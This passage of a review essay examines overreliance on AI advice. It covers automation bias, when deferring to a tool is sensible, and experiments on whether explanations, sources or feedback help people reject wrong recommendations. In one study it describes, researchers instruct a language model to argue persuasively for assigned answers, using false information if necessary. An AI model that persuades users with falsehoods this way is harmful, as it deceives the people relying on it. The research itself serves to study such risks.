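| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, participants with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it. Participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers they would otherwise have given.

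When AI was available, having money at stake made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the third experiment, participants with money at stake but no AI declined 41% of the questions, got 27% right and 32% wrong, and lost about half a cent per question. Those with money at stake and AI declined 8%, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about six cents per question.

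Accepting the advice may have been reasonable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail, and someone who has usually found chatbots reliable could reasonably expect a right answer. In the groups without money at stake, a wrong answer also carried no penalty. The experiments are better evidence that a fluent answer can displace doubt and correct memories than that the people who accepted it were unreasonable. They also leave open whether people would decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right, although answering would then often be the better choice.

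### Assistants that are consistently wrong

If people follow AI advice because they expect it to be right, getting bad advice should make them less likely to follow it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people talk with the same assistant several times. Participants first answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary.

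Their third experiment was the hardest test of the assistant's influence. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time, depending on the group. The last conversation was about a question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The share who gave up their right answer was as follows:

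| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Participant saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participant did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so participants who got no feedback were about as easy to persuade after four wrong arguments as after four right ones.

The 67% may be the easiest figure to defend, even though it looks the worst. The researchers had chosen the four earlier questions so that each participant had been confidently wrong about two of them. A participant who saw the correct answers therefore learned that the assistant had been right about all four and that she had been right about only two. Trusting the assistant on the next question was overreliance, since it was wrong, but it was reasonable given what she had seen.

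People without feedback could judge individual arguments to some extent. In the earlier conversations, when they disagreed with the assistant, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. They apparently didn't infer from their own doubts that the assistant was unreliable. Doctors may often lack feedback too, because a patient they wrongly discharge may go to another hospital the next day.

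In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in their first conversation, the model persuaded the participant 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. These rates probably overstate the danger from a diagnostic tool, because it hasn't been instructed to win an argument.

### People who ignore good advice

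Other research finds that people follow algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasting mistakes were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People tend to underweight human advice too. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer when averaging the two answers would have been more accurate.

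Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and found that the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Ideally, a radiologist would adjust her estimate according to the strength of the AI's evidence, after discounting any information they had both drawn from the same image. The radiologists in the study gave the AI's evidence too little weight and did not account for this overlap.

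*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Access to a language model didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so those with access to it could have improved a good deal but mostly didn't.

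These findings may differ from the others partly because of how strong an opinion people had before they took the advice. In all of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade. A radiologist who has studied an X-ray has her own opinion to defend. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle was has no such opinion, and a student who hasn't looked at the gauge is in much the same position.

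A doctor could therefore follow a tool too readily when she has barely examined a scan and too reluctantly when she has a firm opinion about it. If so, a general instruction to trust the tool less would reduce the first error but increase the second.

### When it is sensible to defer

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and the doctor 75% of the time, the question is yes or no, and their errors are independent. Over 200 cases, the tool will be right and the doctor wrong in $200 \times 0.9 \times 0.25 = 45$. The doctor will be right and the tool wrong in $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 15$. They disagree in 60 cases, and the tool is right in 45 of them, or 75%. More generally, if the tool's accuracy is $a$ and the doctor's is $h$, the odds in favour of the tool when they disagree are

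$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)} = \frac{0.9/0.1}{0.75/0.25} = 3.$$

If all she knows is that they disagree, she should believe the tool. To override it, she needs evidence about this case stronger than 3 to 1. Suppose the scan is blurred, and blur appears in 40% of the disagreements where the tool is wrong but only 10% of those where it is right. This is evidence of 4 to 1 against the tool, so the odds become 4 to 3 in her favour and she should override it. If blur were only twice as common when the tool is wrong, she should still defer.

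Her own reading can also provide this evidence. She is right 75% of the time on average, but on some scans the blood may be so easy to see that she would be right 99 times in 100. Her odds of being right are then 99 to 1, compared with the tool's 9 to 1, so she should trust her own reading. If the tool's accuracy rises to 95% and it disagrees with an average reading of hers, the odds are more than 6 to 1 that the tool is right. People therefore need stronger evidence to override a better tool.

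The doctor's and the tool's errors are probably not independent, because a faint bleed is hard for both to see. Suppose they are both wrong in 10 of the 200 cases, instead of the 5 expected if their errors were independent. When they disagree, the tool is then right in 40 cases and the doctor in 10, so the odds in favor of deferring to the tool rise to 4 to 1. When they agree, they are right 93% of the time, down from 96%. A doctor who doesn't account for this overlap, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study didn't, will be too reassured when the tool agrees with her.

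It can also be sensible to reject a tool's recommendation while accepting that its diagnosis is probably right, because one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose that missing a bleed is ten times as bad as keeping a healthy patient for another scan. The doctor should then order the scan whenever the chance of bleeding is above one in eleven. If she sees a bleed that the tool doesn't detect, and there is a one-in-four chance that she is right, she should order the scan even though the tool is probably correct. The actual chance also depends on how common bleeding is among her patients.

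A person can accept a wrong recommendation without being biased. Deference is sensible when following the advice is the better choice given the evidence she has or could get with reasonable effort, and when stronger evidence against it would change her mind. It becomes bias when she follows the advice even though such evidence is in front of her or easy to get. The flight simulator study is the clearest example of bias, because the participants knew that the gauges were always right and could see them on the same screen as the aid. The mammography results probably involve bias too, since the radiologists had the images in front of them and the training to read them. Participants who heard four wrong arguments without seeing the answers had much less evidence to judge by.

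For the doctor with two minutes, a lot depends on how long it takes to check the recommendation. If she would have to reread the whole scan while another patient waits, signing may be the best she can do. But she has little excuse for signing without looking when the tool points to the one slice that matters and she can open it in five seconds.

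## What explanations do to reliance on right and wrong advice

An explanation that points a doctor to one slice of a scan may help her catch the tool's mistake, which would improve her discrimination (her ability to tell right advice from wrong). It may also just make her more willing to approve the recommendation, because attached reasons make the system look competent. That would change only her criterion (how readily she accepts advice, right or wrong).

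### The early hope

Three well-known experiments found evidence against the main argument for explainable AI. The argument was that people who could see why a system recommended something would notice when the reasons were bad and reject the recommendation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) varied how simple a prediction model was and how much of its working people could see. Making the model simpler and more visible did not help people catch its large errors. In the experiment with law-school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), clinicians received written cases with advice from an AI model. When the model was biased, marked-up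 images explaining its advice did not protect the clinicians from its bias.

Bansal and colleagues' result doesn't mean that explanations make decisions worse overall. Reviewer B, from the earlier example, could become more accurate by accepting more recommendations, both right and wrong, because her tool was usually right. Suppose an explanation leads her to accept 76 of the 80 right recommendations instead of 70, and 14 of the 20 wrong ones instead of 10. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 82%.

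If the tool were right only half the time and she accepted the same shares of right and wrong advice, the explanation would lower her accuracy from 69% to 63%. So two experiments can reach opposite conclusions about whether an explanation improves accuracy because one used a more accurate AI, even if the explanation affected people in the same way.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 296 and 424 participants, that used a board-game-like task and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet people finished faster and often made more accurate decisions, without finding the work any lighter or heavier. Explanations may have made people more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, which would produce this pattern if the advice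 was mostly right. But they could also have helped people recognise good advice more quickly, which would be a real benefit even if people still accepted bad advice.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI where the AI outperformed people. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for the differences between studies.

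Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 studies and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the studies included a condition with this feedback. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases.

The table gives their estimates of Hedges' $g$, which here is the performance of people with AI minus that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, in units of standard deviation. A negative value means the combination did worse. Each comparison is one experimental condition from one study. Given the statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in the interval.

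| Conditions | Comparisons | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The two analyses use the same data but divide it differently. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average. But 148 of the 172 comparisons with explanations came from people who never found out whether the advice was right. Berger and colleagues interpret the original average as mostly reflecting conditions in which nobody could learn to use the explanations. In conditions without explanations, they found that feedback made no clear difference.

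This makes some sense. If a doctor learns the outcome of each case, she might notice that the tool is usually wrong when its heat map highlights the edge of the skull. She would probably not find this pattern with only the heat maps or only the outcomes.

Still, the evidence for the combination is thin: 24 comparisons from at most 10 studies, with an interval that includes zero. The gap between explanations with and without feedback is clearer, at 0.60 with an interval from 0 to 0.94, but none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having an easier task. Berger and colleagues reran their analysis with each of the other factors Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effects stayed the same, but they call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary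 feedback directly.

Neither analysis measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. If a person does worse than an excellent AI, $g$ would be negative even if she does far better than she would without the explanation. Feedback can also simply teach people that the AI is better than they are, which would make them accept more of its advice, right or wrong. In three studies that published results case by case, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, provided the task gave them informative signals. This learning is useful, but it doesn't show that they got better at spotting the AI's errors.

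Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't improve users' accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one experiment, 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Heat maps improved their accuracy when the suggestions were right and encouraged overdiagnosis when they were wrong. In another, 41 medical participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions, and none of the four kinds of explanation much improved their detection of wrong recommendations.

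In a third study, with 116 participants, people who first saw the system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors, while those who first saw its weaknesses underestimated it. Explanations raised participants' confidence in themselves but did not correct either impression.

Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, including those by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues, so their conclusion doesn't just repeat the older findings. But they searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which probably favoured studies by researchers who were looking for failures. They also summarised the studies in words without calculating an average effect, so the review doesn't show how large the problem is.

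### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Language models have made written rationales, one kind of explanation, very easy to produce. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested them in a real selection process at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 proposals for a global health challenge should go on to the next round. They worked with no AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

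Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely than those without it to make the decision GPT-4 recommended, especially when GPT-4 recommended rejection. This figure combines evaluators who saw only a recommendation with those who also saw a rationale, so it doesn't measure the effect of the rationale. Both groups made better decisions than the group without AI. The rationales increased compliance, but they didn't improve decisions any more than bare recommendations did.

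*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, has more detail on when the rationales mattered. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the programme's wider community, each randomly assigned to two of the three conditions. AI help made them 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on an objective criterion. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a subjective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and volunteers responded in the same way.

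The rationales changed people's decisions where the reasons were hardest to verify. An evaluator can check a factual claim about a proposal against the proposal itself, but she can't check a judgement that an idea lacks promise this way, however well GPT-4 words it. Such a judgement is soft information in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

In the title of the earlier version, Lane and colleagues asked whether rationales were an advantage, and they concluded that human judgement remains indispensable for subjective criteria. In the later version, they emphasised that reliance rose with no gain in quality, and warned that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. This warning is tentative, and quality is hard to measure here because, as they noted in the earlier version, it is often hard to say how good a creative idea was even after someone has carried it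 out. Unlike the question of whether a scan shows bleeding, the question of whether a clinic's proposal deserved another look may have no right answer.

### Changing one's mind about a used car

*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports an experiment with clear right answers. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. They received no feedback on how they were doing. About half of them also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the recommendation. The AI's model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until it made clear mistakes on half of the cars.

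The researchers counted how often participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (a harmful change) and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one (a helpful change). Participants averaged 1.0 harmful changes and 0.6 helpful ones, so the advice left them with slightly fewer right answers than they had at first.

Did the explanations cause the harmful changes? Matschak and colleagues answered this with a statistical model of what lay between the explanation and the decision. After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI had seemed, how competent they thought it was, and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. The model gives each link a coefficient, which measures how strongly one thing predicts another when the rest stay the same. The total link between perceived transparency and harmful changes has three parts:

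$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.796 \times 0.265}_{\text{through trust}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.664 \times 0.327}_{\text{through responsibility}} \;\approx\; 0.17$$

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and people with those attitudes made more harmful changes. The second tendency outweighed the first. For helpful changes, none of the separate links was statistically significant.

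This account is about people who felt that the AI was transparent, and they were not always the people who saw explanations. The link from seeing an explanation to feeling that the AI was transparent was only 0.192. Multiplied by 0.17, this gives a total effect through transparency of only about 0.03. The two randomised groups also differed only slightly. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful changes, or about 0.3 more per person over the 12 cars. With 200 participants, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

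As in Skitka's flight simulator study, the ratings came at the end, so the decisions may have shaped the attitudes. The three ratings were also closely related, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.77, so their effects are hard to separate. Matschak and colleagues found that their model fitted better than two alternatives, but a good fit can't establish whether the attitudes or the decisions came first.

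### A format that helped radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most encouraging recent result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025 they asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two images. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses and had no time limit.

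Those with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those with the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The detailed results support this only in part:

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step |
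|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right (first on the list) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
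| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with that reasoning and on 15 with a short answer. If radiologists follow a right diagnosis nine times in ten, one more right diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points, which would be more than half of the advantage over the short answer.

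People given step-by-step reasoning also rejected wrong advice no more often than those given the short answer. Both groups followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with faulty explanations. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty, people given step-by-step reasoning followed it 94% of the time, against 81% for the short answer. This apparent improvement in telling right advice from wrong could reflect differences in the cases, because the two formats produced right and wrong diagnoses on different ones, and GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the step-by-step cases.

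Oddly, readers of step-by-step reasoning followed a right diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was correct. With the other two formats, mistakes in the explanation seem to have made readers less likely to follow the diagnosis. If radiologists had been checking the step-by-step reasoning line by line, one would expect faulty reasoning to have the same effect.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for the difference in advice in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer in a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the scores were 94.0% for step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% for the list and 89.6% for the short answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This second comparison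 is cleaner, but it leaves out the cases where the advice differed most, which removes much of the chance to find a difference. The results make a modest benefit from step-by-step reasoning plausible, but they do not show that it came from catching errors.

The list of five diagnoses is a clearer warning, because radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. This may be surprising, since doctors learn to make such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop thinking about diagnoses that aren't on it. The list and the step-by-step reasoning were each roughly 200 words long, so length alone can't explain the difference between them. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, which is another reason not to choose between formats by asking users which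 they like.

In every group, the radiologists scored lower than GPT-4 did alone. A format can therefore help people and still leave the person and the AI together performing worse than the better of the two alone, as in most of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

### Why reasons might raise acceptance

One proposed mechanism is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and don't weigh the reasons it gives. The link through trust in Matschak and colleagues' model is consistent with this, but has the weaknesses already described. A better test is to vary what the explanation contains. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which completely random supporting material still raised people's trust in an AI's answers. Random material can't justify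 an answer, so its mere presence must have raised trust, though this was an effect on trust and not on decisions.

Jacobs and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Romeo and Conti include, came closer to testing decisions. They gave 220 psychiatrists antidepressant recommendations with no explanation, a placebo explanation or one of two real kinds. When the recommendation was wrong, explanations with little information misled the psychiatrists more than detailed ones did, as one would expect if people were responding to the presence of reasons.

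Lack and colleagues also describe a study of paediatric care in which many participants failed to notice that two explanations prioritised opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said that "the model must know something I don't". They took the contradiction as evidence of the system's superior knowledge, though it ought to have been an excellent reason to reject the advice.

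Another hypothesis is that a fluent, coherent narrative persuades people because it is easy to follow. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its rationale was more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. They randomised whether people saw a rationale, but not how fluent it was. GPT-4 may have written its most coherent rationales about the proposals with the most obvious flaws, in which case evaluators would have been right to follow them. To separate the effect of fluency from the effect of obvious flaws, a study would have to give different people the same reasons about the same proposal, some in polished prose and others in clumsy prose.

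People may also feel less responsible for a decision when the system seems to have reasoned its way to it, and so take less care. Matschak and colleagues' survey supports this, as does the correlation between off-loading responsibility and errors in Skitka's flight simulator. But only Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in another experiment that Romeo and Conti review, manipulated responsibility and observed what people did. They had 93 participants select job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Emphasising participants' responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, while telling them that the system could make mistakes led them to check more. The result for responsibility counts against the mechanism but doesn't rule it out, because being told that one is responsible may not change how responsible one feels.

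With images, a simpler mechanism may be enough to explain the effect. The radiologists who read mammograms with heat maps seem to have concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. This would help them when the tool had coloured the right area and hurt them when it hadn't, even if they had formed no opinion of the tool's competence.

Lack and colleagues argue that when a language model's output reads "first I identify the relevant variables", people are inclined to think of the model as something that reasons. People don't defer to everyone who can reason, but they do defer when they also believe that the model knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines outperforming experts encourage that belief. They conclude that people should actively discourage the practice of asking models for reasons to show to users.

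Lack and colleagues offer no new data for their argument, and their conclusion seems too strong. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study saw the kind of output Lack and colleagues object to, and did at least as well with it as with a short answer. Lack and colleagues' claim that even a perfectly faithful explanation needn't help is more plausible. A model can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer, and the reader may find the description convincing.

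### When explanations have helped

Explanations have helped most reliably when the advice was right. Heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy on correct suggestions, and step-by-step reasoning was associated with high acceptance of correct diagnoses. This help is useful when people give good advice too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray study did. A hospital whose doctors routinely ignore an excellent tool might benefit from adding explanations even if they only raise acceptance, but it would be unwise to rely on them to protect against the tool's errors.

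There are fewer examples of explanations helping people reject wrong advice. Who reads them seems to matter. In recent dermatology experiments, lay people became more prone to automation bias with explanations, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. If Berger and colleagues are right, feedback may also matter, though emergency doctors may often lack it.

In the first version of the MIT Solve study, when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, evaluators who engaged more with the recommendation, as measured by mouse clicks, were more likely to overrule it, especially if it came with a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them a claim to check against the proposal, and they found that the claim was false. But the clicks may have come from people who already disagreed and were looking for reasons to overrule it.

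Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found clearer evidence in an experiment with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help. Explanations could reduce overreliance, but only under some conditions. They attribute this to the effort and benefits of using an explanation, including the effort of checking it. A person can trace a proposed route through a maze with a finger and see whether it runs into a wall.

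## What an explanation lets the reader check

An explanation can help a person check whether an AI's recommendation is right or whether the system reached it in an acceptable way, but an explanation that helps with one check may be no use for the other. A person who traces the AI's route through a maze finds out whether the recommended exit is right but learns nothing about how the program chose it, which hardly matters for a maze. How the system chose can matter a great deal for a loan, because a model might refuse an applicant who would have defaulted, but do so because of her postcode.

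### When a check is worth making

Checking cost is the time and effort it takes to find out whether a recommendation is right. Let $q$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $s$ the chance that a check would find and correct the error, $L$ the loss this would avoid, and $c$ the checking cost. The check is worth making if

$$q \times s \times L > c.$$

An explanation can change both $s$ and $c$. For example, a company's lawyer asks an AI tool on 20 October whether the company can leave a supply contract by the end of the year without a penalty, and the tool answers yes. In one version, the tool explains that the agreement lets either party terminate for convenience, as is normal in such contracts, and that there is still time to give notice. In another version, it only links to clause 14.2 on page 31. The clause requires 90 days' written notice, and only 72 days of the year remain.

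The rationale mentions the right issue, but the lawyer can't tell from it that the answer is wrong. With the link, she needs only a calendar to check the answer. Suppose her time costs $3 a minute, the tool is wrong in 5% of such cases, and a wrong answer costs the company $3,000.

| What the lawyer does | $c$ | $s$ | $q \times s \times L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the rationale (1 minute) | $3 | 0.01 | $1.50 |
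| Opens the clause (2 minutes) | $6 | 0.6 | $90 |
| Reads the whole contract (1 hour) | $180 | 0.9 | $135 |

A reader who opens only the linked clause will miss more errors than one who reads the whole document, because the tool may have linked to the wrong clause or overlooked an amendment at the back. But opening the clause is the only one of these checks that is worth the effort.

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, checking becomes less worthwhile as the adviser gets better. Reading the whole contract would be worthwhile only if the tool were wrong more than about once in 15 answers. Opening the clause takes much less time, so it would be worthwhile even if the tool were wrong only once in 250.

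The condition leaves out the chance that a check leads someone to reject good advice. It also assumes that the same person bears $c$ and $L$. In practice, the lawyer spends the hour checking and the company pays the penalty, or the doctor spends the two minutes and the patient has the bleed. An approver who considers only the effects on herself will check less than her employer or patient would want.

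### What the maze experiments varied

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people deciding whether to look into AI advice make roughly this kind of comparison, mostly without noticing. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and otherwise have little effect.

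In the experiments, each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Half the participants saw only the recommended exit, and half also saw the route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference on 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on the 25 by 25 ones. On 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. People therefore weren't just rejecting more advice of every kind, which would have lowered their accuracy because the AI was usually right.

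Some people then got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to follow square by square. People accepted more wrong exits with the words than with the highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also overrelied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between a recommendation alone for 100 credits and one with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

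The comparison of highlighting with words is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the two differed only in how much effort it took to use the information. It's less clear that people were considering whether checking was worth the effort. A blue line beyond a wall would catch the eye of someone who wasn't considering that, though this wouldn't explain the effect of the bonus.

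A bigger limitation is that the researchers designed the explanations so that every error was visible, such as a line crossing a wall, but a misread scan has no equivalent sign. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports Vasconcelos's view that developers have few techniques that make checking substantially easier than doing the task by hand, and her suggestion that "maybe we need to build some."

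### Why most explanations don't make the answer easier to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare a maze to a class of problems in computer science that may take exponentially long to solve but have solutions that are quick to check. The person can therefore check the AI's solution without repeating its search.

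Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the AI's recommendation. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the other three, people did just as well without the explanation, when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. In all five results where the explanation did allow verification, people working with the AI did better than either alone. This split would be more convincing if the experiments had been sorted by people who hadn't seen the results, but Fok and Weld sorted them themselves after the results were known.

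Two explanations of the same kind can differ in whether they let the reader verify an answer. Fok and Weld give two examples that both use highlighted text. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from those words alone. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, the AI might answer yes and highlight "the special effects wowed me" in a review that ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words sound favourable, and the reader has to read the rest of the review to find out that the answer is wrong.

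A small change to the question can also make a useful explanation useless. A highlighted route proves that an exit is reachable, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, since there may be another way. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest route to each.

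Feature weights do worst by this standard because they describe the model's process, which rarely lets a reader tell whether the answer is right. The AI may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, or a bad reason for a right one. A reader who spots a bad reason still has to solve the problem herself to find out whether the answer is wrong. For some decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, no explanation would be enough, because nobody can verify today whether the borrower will repay in three years.

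Fok and Weld's claim applies only to whether a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Explanations that nobody can verify can still raise accuracy by making people accept more advice from a good tool. They also acknowledge that explanations can help people understand an AI's abilities better over time.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Language models can supply a rationale and links to sources. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of each. They asked 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a model's answer, which was right half the time and came with a rationale, three sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

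| | Neither | Rationale | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

The rationale made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When everyone's answers were pooled, discrimination ($d'$) between right and wrong answers was about −0.3 with no rationale or sources and 0.15 with sources alone. Discrimination could fall below zero because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers tended to look more plausible than the true ones. Adding a rationale to the sources undid most of their benefit when the model was wrong.

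Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. They also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so clicking may not explain the whole difference. They still accepted the wrong answer more than half the time, although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

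The 189 had little reason to check, since the researchers paid everyone $3.75 regardless of their answers. $L$ was close to zero for them, so almost any effort spent checking was too much. A lawyer who may lose a client has more reason to click.

Some of the model's wrong answers came with rationales that contradicted themselves. One rationale included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the rationale contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. This is a useful reduction for a check that requires no clicking, but participants still usually accepted an answer that the text below it disproved. Only three of the 12 wrong rationales had contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

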